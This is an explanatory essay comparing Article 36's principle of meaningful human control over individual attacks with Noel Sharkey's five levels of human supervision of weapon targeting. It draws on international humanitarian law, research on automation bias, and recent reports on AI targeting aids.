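# Richard Moyes and Noel Sharkey on human control of weapons

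## Background: autonomous weapons, the law on attacks and the groups involved

Autonomous weapons are weapon systems that, once activated, select and strike targets without further human action. Some are already in service, and since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether to adopt new rules for them. Much of the discussion concerns how much control the user of a weapon must keep, and what the user must know and do to count as being in control. Richard Moyes's organisation, the British group Article 36, argued that every attack must be under "meaningful human control". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), ranked five ways of dividing the choice of a target between a human and a computer and judged which are acceptable. Both draw on the law of armed conflict, and Sharkey also draws on research into how people supervise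 machines.

### What an autonomous weapon is

The kind of loitering munition that armies use against radars is a flying bomb with a radio receiver. An operator launches it towards an area where enemy air defences may be working, and it circles there until the receiver picks up a signal that matches a stored type of radar. Then it dives on the source and explodes. The operator chooses the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar or the moment of the strike, and may learn of both only afterwards.

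The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, a different body from ICRAC) defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A weapon counts as autonomous if, after a human activates it, sensor readings trigger the use of force by matching a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the definition, as do the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves, weapons that lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that only advises a human on targets, although Sharkey's ranking covers such software.

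Armed forces have mostly used these weapons within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians. It says a human operator watches almost every system in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC expects these limits to loosen as militaries invest in swarms, AI for targeting and loitering munitions for offensive use.

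Moyes and Sharkey broadly share this definition but stress different parts of it. When they gave evidence together to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), Moyes spoke of sensors that determine where and when force occurs, while Sharkey said the key factor was "delegation of the decision to kill". They also classify borderline systems differently. For Moyes, a missile-defence system that fires at a matching radar signature has the structure of an autonomous weapon, though its users keep it under effective control. Sharkey classes such systems separately, as weapons that sense and react to military objects. He calls the loitering munition a "cusp weapon", because the radar it finds could be on a hospital roof. The ICRC's wider definition covers all these systems.

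Officials often respond to worries about autonomous weapons by giving assurances that a human will stay "in the loop" or "in control". Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, pointed to examples from Britain and the United States and objected that nobody had made clear what these phrases meant. The phrases could describe someone who presses a button to start an attack, or even someone who programs a weapon for a mission. In the radar example, three officers could all be in the loop in some sense, though only the first would have looked at the target. The first might study the site on live video, find out what stands around it, decide that it is a lawful target and fire. The second might see a symbol that a computer has placed on a map and press a button within seconds. The third might enter a search area and a radar type before launch and take no further part.

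### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Many of its rules on targeting appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and they apply to "attacks". Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Firing a gun back at an incoming aircraft is therefore an attack in the legal sense, just as dropping a bomb is.

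Three articles matter most for the debate about control:

- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, which include any attack without a specific military objective. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Lawyers call this second rule proportionality.
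- Article 52 limits attacks on objects to military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In case of doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.
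- Article 57 sets out precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain if the harm would be excessive. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

For the loitering munition, verification means establishing that the signal comes from an air-defence radar rather than, say, a civilian airport. Weighing the harm means knowing who is near the radar. The duty to cancel means that if an ambulance convoy stops beside the radar, someone should notice and call the weapon off. An operator who launched the weapon an hour earlier had to rely on predictions for the first two tasks and may be unable to do the third.

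The ICRC concludes that users must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and that they can do so only under strict limits on targets and surroundings. It also holds that humans must make these judgements and remain accountable for them. Some military lawyers disagree, reading article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it, so that a machine might one day perform it just as well. The article's phrase "those who plan or decide" supports the ICRC's reading, although negotiators in 1977 had little reason to consider that a machine might do either.

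The treaty leaves open how large a single attack can be. According to the Case Matrix Network, a reference service on the law of war crimes, the Red Cross commentary treats an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. Writing for Article 36 in 2016, Moyes accepted that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, as long as it has some boundary in space, time or concept. The ICRC defines an attack more narrowly. In its view, an attack occurs each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, and begins when a human activates the weapon. It acknowledges that others hold different views.

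This matters in practice because people make the legal judgements attack by attack, so a rule requiring human control over each attack is stricter when "attack" is defined more narrowly. Suppose a commander sends twenty loitering munitions over a province for a day. If the whole operation is one attack, a single judgement about its likely overall results might cover all twenty strikes. If each strike is an attack, the commander needs grounds for thinking each one will be lawful.

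### Supervisory control and automation bias

Engineers were studying how people oversee capable machines long before diplomats took up the question. In what engineers call supervisory control, a human sets the machine's task, monitors it and adjusts it from time to time, while a computer does part of the work through its own sensors and controls. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, listed power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems as examples. They wrote that specialists in human factors concentrated on the design of displays and controls after the Second World War, and later analysed the human and the machine as one control loop. Computers then changed the operator's job to directing a process that the computer ran.

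Sheridan and Hennessy reported on a workshop of nine experts held in Florida in February 1983. The experts acknowledged that they did not yet know how best to allocate functions between people and computers, or how errors arise between the two. They concluded that supervisory control reduces the operator's manual work but still depends on the operator's decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them.

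The practice of ranking ways to divide work between human and computer goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. This Massachusetts Institute of Technology technical report covered the remote control of undersea vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors, used for jobs such as searching for and recovering objects. Sheridan and Verplank examined how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation, and their scale of ten levels became a standard reference. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At the middle levels, the computer offers a set of options, narrows them down, recommends one, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

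Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, applied this approach to weapons. He proposed describing them by their level of supervisory control instead of sorting them into autonomous and semi-autonomous. His list repeats the undersea scale's limited time to veto almost word for word. That scale helped engineers compare designs, whereas Sharkey wanted to know which arrangements let a human make the judgements that IHL requires.

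Other researchers have criticised the ten-level scale for reducing automation to a single number. They separate four stages at which a computer can help: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single number would not show, for example, that a weapon system is highly automated in the first two stages but leaves the choice of action entirely to a person.

People supervising weapons are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and not look for evidence against it. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, explained it through the familiar distinction between fast, automatic reasoning, which is enough for riding a bicycle, and slow, deliberative reasoning, which a diplomatic decision needs. Fast reasoning starts first and tends to accept information as true. Slow reasoning can overrule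 it, but takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. An operator who has a few seconds and a target on the screen is therefore likely to agree with the computer, even when it has made an error that the human check is meant to catch.

Sharkey also described how automatic reasoning invents causes and intentions, so that people loading rakes onto a truck may seem to be loading rifles. It also ignores missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle may look hostile to an observer who has not seen the wolf threatening his goats. Much of this is general psychology, and experiments with similar tasks are needed to show how far it applies to trained weapons crews.

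### Moyes, Sharkey and their organisations

Moyes worked in landmine clearance and bomb disposal before moving into weapons policy. He was director of policy at the charity Action on Armed Violence and co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of groups that sought the 2008 treaty against cluster bombs. By 2013 he was a managing partner of Article 36, a not-for-profit organisation that works on weapons policy and law. It is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.

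In March 2012 Article 36 called for a ban on military systems that can select and attack targets autonomously. It also coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36's reports and policy papers with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate.

Sharkey was a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. He began to warn the public about autonomous weapons in 2007, in the *Guardian*. In 2009 he founded ICRAC with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. Its members are scholars and other experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. At first they wrote academic papers while Sharkey tried to interest the press. He said those years had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham, 2013, *Report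 of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

The two groups worked closely together. Maya Brehm, a consultant for Article 36, wrote an article with Sharkey in 2014 that set out an early version of his five levels.

### The Campaign and the UN weapons convention

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations established the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. It launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. According to its launch statement (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013), nine organisations then sat on its steering committee, including Article 36, ICRAC and Human Rights Watch. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator. Article 36 and ICRAC describe themselves as founding members.

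The day before the launch, about 65 campaigners met to plan their work, and Moyes reported back from the workshop on technical questions. According to Wareham's record, he said the participants broadly agreed on the need for human control over attacks, but had "probably raised more questions than we answered". The Campaign is now called Stop Killer Robots, and Moyes was coordinating it when he appeared before the Lords in 2023.

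Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. It has separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before such lasers were widely used. In November 2013 the convention's 117 parties accepted a French proposal to hold an expert meeting on autonomous weapons, which took place in May 2014. The discussion later moved to a Group of Governmental Experts, which reports to the parties.

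The CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a new protocol, or a single sentence of a report, even if nearly all the others want it. A protocol that passes binds only the states that join it.

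## The two positions: control over each attack and five levels of control over targeting

### Where Article 36's phrase came from

Article 36 developed its position in reply to the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less definite in a 2011 doctrine note. In it, the ministry described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and considered this legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

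Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) is about the gap between the promise and the note. The group observed that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control without further detail would cover even the most autonomous weapon. It asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involved. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre traced the first use of the phrase to this document.

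The 2013 paper listed three requirements and said there might be others. Those who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects in that place. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

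Article 36 did not condemn every weapon that fires by itself. Ships already carried automatic anti-missile guns, and some munitions used sensors to find vehicles. The usual defence of these weapons is that the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where and for how long it operates. Article 36 did not reject that reasoning but objected that the ministry gave no guidance on how tight the limits had to be. It feared that the lack of guidance would lead to a "slippery slope" towards less and less control.

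Article 36 also disagreed with the ministry about the law. The ministry treated distinction and proportionality as difficult problems that artificial intelligence would probably be able to solve in less than fifteen years. Article 36 replied that they have no definitive solution. Nobody can state the exact point at which expected harm to civilians becomes excessive, so a commander has to make a moral judgement, which others then dispute, and the law develops through these decisions and disputes. A commander's compliance also has value only because the commander could have chosen to break the law, and hardly anyone would want a machine that was free to do so. On this view, handing the judgement to a machine would change the nature of the law even if the machine's results were good.

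### The legal argument

Moyes set out the argument more fully in a background paper for the CCW expert meeting of April 2016, which starts from two premises. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Together they imply that some human control is necessary and that it has to reach a certain threshold, which Article 36 calls "meaningful". The second premise is more demanding, because hardly any government defends weapons with no human control, but many arrangements that officials describe as having a human in the loop could fall short of substantive control.

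The legal argument starts from the premise that the law binds people. A munition that strikes heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process, not applying the rule of distinction. The commander who launched it is supposed to have foreseen the results when deciding that the attack was lawful. In Moyes's view, diplomats who ask whether autonomous weapons will be able to "follow the law" are already treating a machine as a legal agent.

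The rules on attacks refer to a specific objective and to the circumstances at the time. Those who plan or decide upon an attack therefore have to judge that objective at that time, and they need a means of acting on their judgement. This is why Article 36 speaks of control as well as judgement. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the working of a machine.

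A weapon therefore may not proceed from one attack to another without a new human judgement, and may not set its own military objective. Programming the judgement into the machine beforehand would not satisfy the rules, because they require a decision case by case. Moyes and Heather Roff made the same argument in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the same meeting. They placed the duty at the tactical level, the lowest of the three levels at which armed forces plan, so a general's approval of a campaign does not count as control over the attacks within it.

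Article 36 thinks existing law is not enough because it does not say how far apart the strikes in one attack can be. An autonomous weapon could strike widely scattered objects that fit one target profile, and its users could call the whole operation a single attack. If "attack" came to cover larger areas and longer periods, a human would still formally judge every attack, but with less knowledge of the individual strikes. A commander might then approve a large operation for its expected overall results even though some of its strikes would be unlawful on their own.

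Moyes gave the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they stand close together in an area that the commander knows, it may be reasonable to let a weapon strike each of them. As they spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about what surrounds each vehicle, and at some point, which the law does not specify, the legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Article 36 thinks an explicit requirement of meaningful human control would push states towards smaller and more specific attacks. It doubts that national weapon reviews could do this alone, since reviewers would be testing new weapons against legal terms whose meaning those same weapons were broadening.

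Horowitz and Scharre questioned the need for an additional requirement if a future weapon could be used in full compliance with the law of armed conflict. They found three possible reasons for one in the debate: keeping someone accountable when a weapon fails, keeping humans morally responsible for killing, and preventing accidents with weapons that are lawful only while they work properly. Article 36's argument about attacks adds another reason, that compliance itself may come to mean less.

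Better target recognition by machines would not refute the argument, which depends on reading article 57 as a duty that only humans can perform. Some military lawyers dispute that reading. The argument also relies on a prediction about how states will interpret a word, which Article 36 presents as a risk rather than something that has already happened. The phrase "control over individual attacks" is no more precise than the word "attack". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were already using "meaningful human control" without the qualifier "over individual attacks", so that it could equally mean control over a weapon system or over certain of its functions.

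### Four elements of control, and the effect of area and time

The 2016 papers replaced the three requirements with four "key elements":

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon responds in expected ways and seldom fails. When it does fail, it does so without causing the outcomes its users want to avoid. The people who actually use it can understand how it works.
- **Accurate information.** The user knows what the attack is meant to achieve and what it must avoid, which objects the weapon will treat as targets, how it applies force, and what surroundings it will work in, including whether civilians are there.
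- **Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.** Someone activates the weapon while the information is still current. If the weapon operates for a long time, someone may also need to be able to stop it.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** This covers the commander and also the wider organisation that produces and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

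Roff and Moyes applied these elements across the life of a weapon. Designers and trainers create the conditions for control before a conflict, commanders exercise control during attacks, and legal procedures assign responsibility afterwards. Roff and Moyes wrote that when a weapon works faster than people can react, intervention might come from "another system, process, or human", which would seem to allow an automatic cut-off.

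The scheme is most concrete about the area and period in which a weapon operates independently. Moyes argued that predictability depends less on the weapon itself than on how it interacts with its surroundings, and a commander knows less about those surroundings as the area and period grow. People and vehicles may enter or leave unexpectedly, and the commander's intentions may change after launch. For surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period therefore means less control.

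Suppose that civilian lorries resembling the weapon's targets appear unpredictably, on average once an hour in every ten square kilometres. A weapon that searches ten square kilometres for one hour would come across one such lorry on average, while one that searches a hundred square kilometres for six hours would come across sixty. Commanders with good intelligence might be able to deal with one lorry in advance, but they could hardly deal with sixty.

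The condition about equal complexity matters because a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small area on land. No single limit in square kilometres or hours would therefore suit every weapon. Article 36 added in 2017 that the elements affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile, which more objects will fit by accident, may need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile.

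In that paper, Article 36 turned the elements into questions for officials who review new weapons. Which civilian objects or people might fit the target profile? Can the weapon report enough for a commander to decide whether it should continue? Can the commander switch it off or change its settings after activation? Officials would have to repeat the review when software changed, or when someone reconfigured an armed drone to take its targets from a separate computer. Article 36 did not propose scoring the answers, and it acknowledged that it had drawn no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. It also said it was not asking for absolute control, since using any weapon involves some uncertainty.

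Article 36 deliberately left "meaningful" undefined. Moyes described the phrase as a way to structure a debate in which states would decide how much control was necessary. States with different hopes for the technology could accept the principle first and negotiate its content later. He considered "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" just as vague, but preferred "meaningful" because it is general and suggests human meaning rather than something technical or bureaucratic. The 2017 paper called the word a placeholder. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) later tried to define it more precisely in a paper for ICRAC.

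Article 36's legal aim was more definite than its wording. According to its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), the group wanted a treaty that would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks, and so prohibit weapons that operate without it. Horowitz and Scharre warned that an undefined phrase could become "an empty platitude" that only appears to settle the matter. The key elements partly answer this objection because they give negotiators specific points to argue about, but they do not specify how far apart Moyes's fighting vehicles may be.

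### Sharkey on hurried decisions

Sharkey focused on the operator and asked what a person at a screen can judge in the time available. In his 2016 chapter, he proposed combining the best of human abilities with the best of computer functions, which he expected to serve humanitarian ends better than leaving control to programs. Speaking for ICRAC (2014) at a CCW meeting that November, he asked governments that promised a human in the loop to explain exactly what they meant and to say whether that human would have a chance to deliberate before using force.

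Sharkey bases his case on the distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning, which he took from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In his 2018 guidelines, he named four weaknesses of automatic reasoning that make it unsafe for choosing targets.

An operator who reasons automatically neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt, so something that might be a legitimate target looks like one. The operator also invents causes and intentions. Because automatic reasoning is biased towards believing and confirming, an operator who accepts a computer's suggestion then selects evidence that fits it. The operator also ignores absent evidence, such as an unseen wolf that would explain why a man is firing a rifle. A sharper picture of the man would not correct this error, because the operator needs the time or inclination to look around.

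### The five levels and the verdict on each

Sharkey's levels describe who selects the target and what the human still has to do. The table gives his verdicts of 2018.

| Level | Division of work | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target and then starts the attack | Ideal | The person understands the situation, has time to think and can call off the attack |
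| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Hurry or distraction could hide the fact that a target is unlawful |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Experiments have shown that this arrangement creates automation bias |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | The time pressure leaves no room for doubt, and the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes |
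| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable | The weapon is autonomous in both selecting targets and applying force |

At level 2 the operator must be free to reject the whole list of suggested targets. In the early version of the scheme, Sharkey and Brehm wrote that the operator must be able to assess whether any of the targets is permissible, and to select the one likely to cause the least harm to civilians. In 2018 Sharkey also warned that an operator in a hurry will tend to take the target at the top of a ranked list.

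Sharkey departs most clearly from common assurances about human control at level 3, where a person approves every attack. He cited an experiment with an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles, in which operators at this level became much less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. An uncertain operator at level 3 can prevent an attack by withholding approval, but at level 4 the weapon fires if the operator is still uncertain when the time runs out, even though IHL requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt. As an example of the errors caused by having little time to veto, Sharkey cited the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq.

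The line between levels 1 and 3 is less clear than it looks in the table. Sharkey and Brehm had defined level 1 as a human selecting the target. In the 2018 version the human "deliberates about a target", and Sharkey did not say who has to find it. An analyst who spends an afternoon investigating a single target proposed by a computer seems to fit both levels. Sharkey made his verdict on level 2 depend on whether the human really deliberates, but he set no such condition for level 3. His reasons would support a narrower rule against quick approval. To reject level 3 altogether, he would also have to claim that a single recommendation biases people even when they have plenty of time.

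Automatic defences against missiles and shells are another hard case. Sharkey and Brehm noted that these systems finish their task within seconds, so operators can do little except switch them on and off. That puts them at level 4 or 5, both of which Sharkey calls unacceptable. Yet ICRAC allowed in its *Closing statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) that a general ban might exempt "certain purely defensive, automated systems". The levels alone cannot justify that exception, because it depends on what the weapon shoots at and where. Sharkey and Brehm observed that armies had so far placed such systems in uncluttered surroundings without civilians.

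### The five conditions

Sharkey ended the 2018 guidelines with five conditions that he called necessary for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. be fully aware of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
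4. have enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm may follow;
5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

These conditions are almost the same as the standards that ICRAC presented to the CCW in May 2014. Horowitz and Scharre reproduce ICRAC's statement, which lists three "minimum necessary standards". The first contains Sharkey's conditions 1 and 2, the second contains 3 and 4, and the third is condition 5. Much of the wording is identical, but the 2018 version ties awareness to the moment of starting a specific attack and adds the example of a target that loses its legitimacy. Sharkey and Brehm had already published the text in February 2014 as the requirements for level 1. In a 2019 statement, ICRAC applied the same conditions to "each and every attack".

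In the 2018 guidelines, the conditions both describe level 1, which Sharkey calls the ideal, and set the minimum for any meaningful control. These two roles are hard to reconcile, because if the conditions are a minimum, a level 2 system must also meet all of them, and it then differs from level 1 only in that a computer has drawn up the list of targets.

Horowitz and Scharre considered the conditions unrealistic. They wrote that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a stone after throwing it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. They argued that the pilot still has meaningful control because he or she makes an informed decision and understands how the missile will behave.

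A literal requirement for "full" awareness and a means of aborting every attack would rule out ordinary artillery, which ICRAC has not proposed doing. The objection has less force against weapons that search for their own targets. A shell lands within a minute or so where someone chose to aim it, so the gunner's information has little time to go out of date. But a loitering munition may select a radar to attack long after launch, and Sharkey's second and fifth conditions would require someone to be able to see what had changed by then and call off the strike.

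## Where the two positions agree and differ

### What both require

Moyes and Sharkey both think that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person can exercise real judgement. Both think the person needs to know the target and its surroundings, have time to judge, and have some way of stopping the attack. Sharkey presented his five conditions as necessary for "meaningful human control", so he was spelling out what Article 36's phrase requires rather than proposing an alternative to it. In 2013 Article 36 stated that its own staff were also part of ICRAC, Sharkey's group.

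The two lists of requirements overlap only partly. Article 36's list includes reliable technology and accountability, which Sharkey's conditions leave out. Sharkey always requires a means of aborting the attack, whereas Article 36 wrote in 2016 that a capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for weapons that operate for longer periods. Roff and Moyes wrote that "timely" action could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context, but Sharkey requires time for a human to think.

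Both also rely on the legal presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, which Sharkey used to argue against level 4. In Article 36's 2019 discussion paper *Target profiles*, Moyes used it to argue against a proposed safeguard that makes a weapon hold its fire when its sensors recognise an ambulance. The weapon would hold its fire only for what its designers had programmed it to recognise, so civilians would have to identify themselves as civilians. Moyes suggested that commanders should allow for the safeguard failing when they estimate the harm from an attack.

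### What the human has to judge

Article 36 wants a human judgement about each attack, which may include several strikes, whereas Sharkey's levels concern the choice of each target. Moyes's example of a group of fighting vehicles shows how much these can differ. Moyes did not discuss the example in terms of Sharkey's levels, so this comparison is an inference from their texts.

In a hypothetical attack, a commander watches six armoured vehicles in a field half a kilometre across on video for an hour and sees no civilians. The commander then fires a munition that releases six small warheads. Each one searches for the heat of an engine and strikes the vehicle it finds, and the attack takes two minutes. Article 36 could accept this as a single attack under meaningful human control, because the area is small, the commander knows it well and the information is recent. But the attack also matches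 Sharkey's description of level 5, because the program selects and strikes each vehicle with no further human involvement.

Article 36 (2015) listed four things that reduce a user's control: longer operation, a wider area, broader target profiles and more cluttered surroundings. Changing the example in any of these ways changes Article 36's likely answer but not the example's level on Sharkey's scale.

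| Version of the example | Article 36's likely answer | Sharkey's level |
|---|---|---|
| Six vehicles in a known field, two minutes | Could be acceptable | 5 |
| The same field, but the weapon waits six hours for vehicles to arrive | Doubtful, unless someone can follow events and stop the weapon | 5 |
| Vehicles scattered over 100 square kilometres of farmland | Probably unacceptable, because the commander cannot know what is near each vehicle | 5 |
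| Vehicles scattered over 100 square kilometres of empty desert | Could be acceptable if the commander has good grounds for thinking that no civilians are there | 5 |
| The weapon finishes with one group and moves on to another in the next valley | Unacceptable without a new human judgement | 5 |

The number of strikes also matters. Moyes considered a weapon that responds to any engine heat and so cannot tell civilian vehicles from military ones. Suppose two civilian lorries drive into the field, where there are six military vehicles, and every vehicle is equally likely to be hit. A weapon that strikes once has a six in eight chance of hitting a military vehicle. A weapon that strikes six different vehicles will hit one and a half lorries on average. With eighteen lorries in the field, the single strike has only a one in four chance of hitting a military vehicle, and the six strikes will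 hit four and a half lorries on average. A commander who did not know that lorries fit the target profile could not make a sensible judgement about proportionality in either case.

The level 5 label for the first version depends on what counts as "the target". In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini discussed a very similar weapon, a salvo of missiles that divide a row of tanks among themselves. They classed the salvo as level 1 because the operator has already identified "that specific line of enemy tanks", even though each missile seems to choose for itself. They did not extend this classification to a missile that searches a "kill box", an area in which the operator expects to find targets but has not picked any.

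On their reading, Article 36 and Sharkey can agree about the known field, but they still disagree about the desert if the commander knows only that enemy vehicles are somewhere in it. Article 36 could allow the weapon to search there because the risk to civilians is low, while under Sharkey's scheme nobody has chosen the targets. Even where there are no civilians, a vehicle's crew may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking them. A person looking at each vehicle might notice this, which is a reason to prefer Sharkey's answer.

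### Whether approving a machine's choice can be enough

Sharkey rejects level 3, where a person approves a target that a program has selected. Article 36 was concerned with whether the approval was informed. In 2016 it objected only to uninformed button-pressing, and its 2013 paper required operators to know why an object "has been suggested as a target", which implies that they may receive suggestions.

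The disagreement depends partly on how people behave when they approve a computer's choice. The Tomahawk experiment Sharkey cites comes from Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), a paper on the ethical problems of computer aids for military decisions. Its operators supervised missiles in flight and allocated them. In related work on the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, Cummings and a co-author tested a simple prototype decision aid and also found a potential for automation bias.

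This evidence supports Sharkey's concern but not a complete ban on level 3. In his summary, Sharkey doesn't say how many people took part, how long they had to decide, how far their accuracy fell when the computer was wrong, or how he matched the experimental conditions to his levels. If the operators were in a hurry, the result may show only that hurried approval is unsafe, which Article 36 would readily accept. Allocating missiles is also a different task from deciding whether a building is a lawful target.

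Sharkey's evidence against level 4 is the Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq, when US Army batteries hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Sharkey gave the year as 2004, but the shootdowns took place in March and April 2003. Amoroso and Tamburrini also cited them, as a tragic result of automation bias. The shootdowns show that a human presence does not reliably stop a fatal mistake. Two incidents cannot show how often such mistakes happen, or separate the effect of time pressure from those of poor training or faulty identification equipment. They also provide little evidence about level 3, where no attack happens until someone approves it.

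Training may not solve the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

More recent evidence from soldiers points the other way. For *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow the computer, which was greatest when the expected harm to civilians was high. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this reluctance.

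This counts against Sharkey's claim that level 3 creates automation bias, at least as a general rule. A reluctant operator at level 3 withholds approval, which is the safer mistake when a target may be civilian. But an operator who distrusts the computer may also ignore a correct warning. The finding on explanations is a problem for designers too. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted weapons to explain their suggestions so that people would not trust them blindly, yet in this study explanations made people less resistant. That helps only if the explanations also let people spot the computer's errors.

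Experiments do not reproduce the workload of a war, and evidence on how armed forces actually work with AI is still limited, as Resnick Samotin (2026) noted. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) described militaries rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) cited reports from the war between Israel and Hamas to argue that current AI targeting aids leave humans in control in name only, because many targets and short deadlines leave little time for careful review.

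According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), AI systems reportedly helped to identify and prioritise around 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American campaign in Iran, with humans formally in the loop. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Sharkey's objection would be hard to answer if one person at a time had to approve them all, but fifty people sharing the work around the clock could give each target about 72 minutes of one person's attention. The number of targets therefore doesn't establish how well people reviewed them. To judge that, investigators would need to know how long each review took, what the reviewers saw and how often they rejected a target.

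Article 36 has since moved closer to Sharkey. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop using AI systems to recommend targets until international rules are in place. They wrote that the pattern so far was "an increased volume of attacks with scant human evaluation". Their proposed halt would cover programs that offer a list of targets as well as those that offer a single target, so it is stricter for now than Sharkey's position, which conditionally accepts level 2. But the halt would be temporary, and the rules they want would stop AI from being the "primary basis" for decisions about life and death. Article 36 could therefore still accept a system whose suggestions a person investigates independently.

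### An open principle or fixed verdicts

In 2017 Article 36 described human control as a "broad principle" with no single hard boundary, although it allowed that some technologies might always fail to meet it. Such a principle can cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet, including systems whose sensors, computers and explosives are in different places. But two governments could ask Article 36's review questions about the same weapon and reach opposite answers without either clearly breaking the rule.

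Sharkey's levels are easier to apply than Moyes's approach because an inspector can ask whether a person or a program selects the target, and whether a person must approve the attack before it begins. But Sharkey judges each level acceptable or unacceptable regardless of the setting, so automatic missile defences fit his scheme badly.

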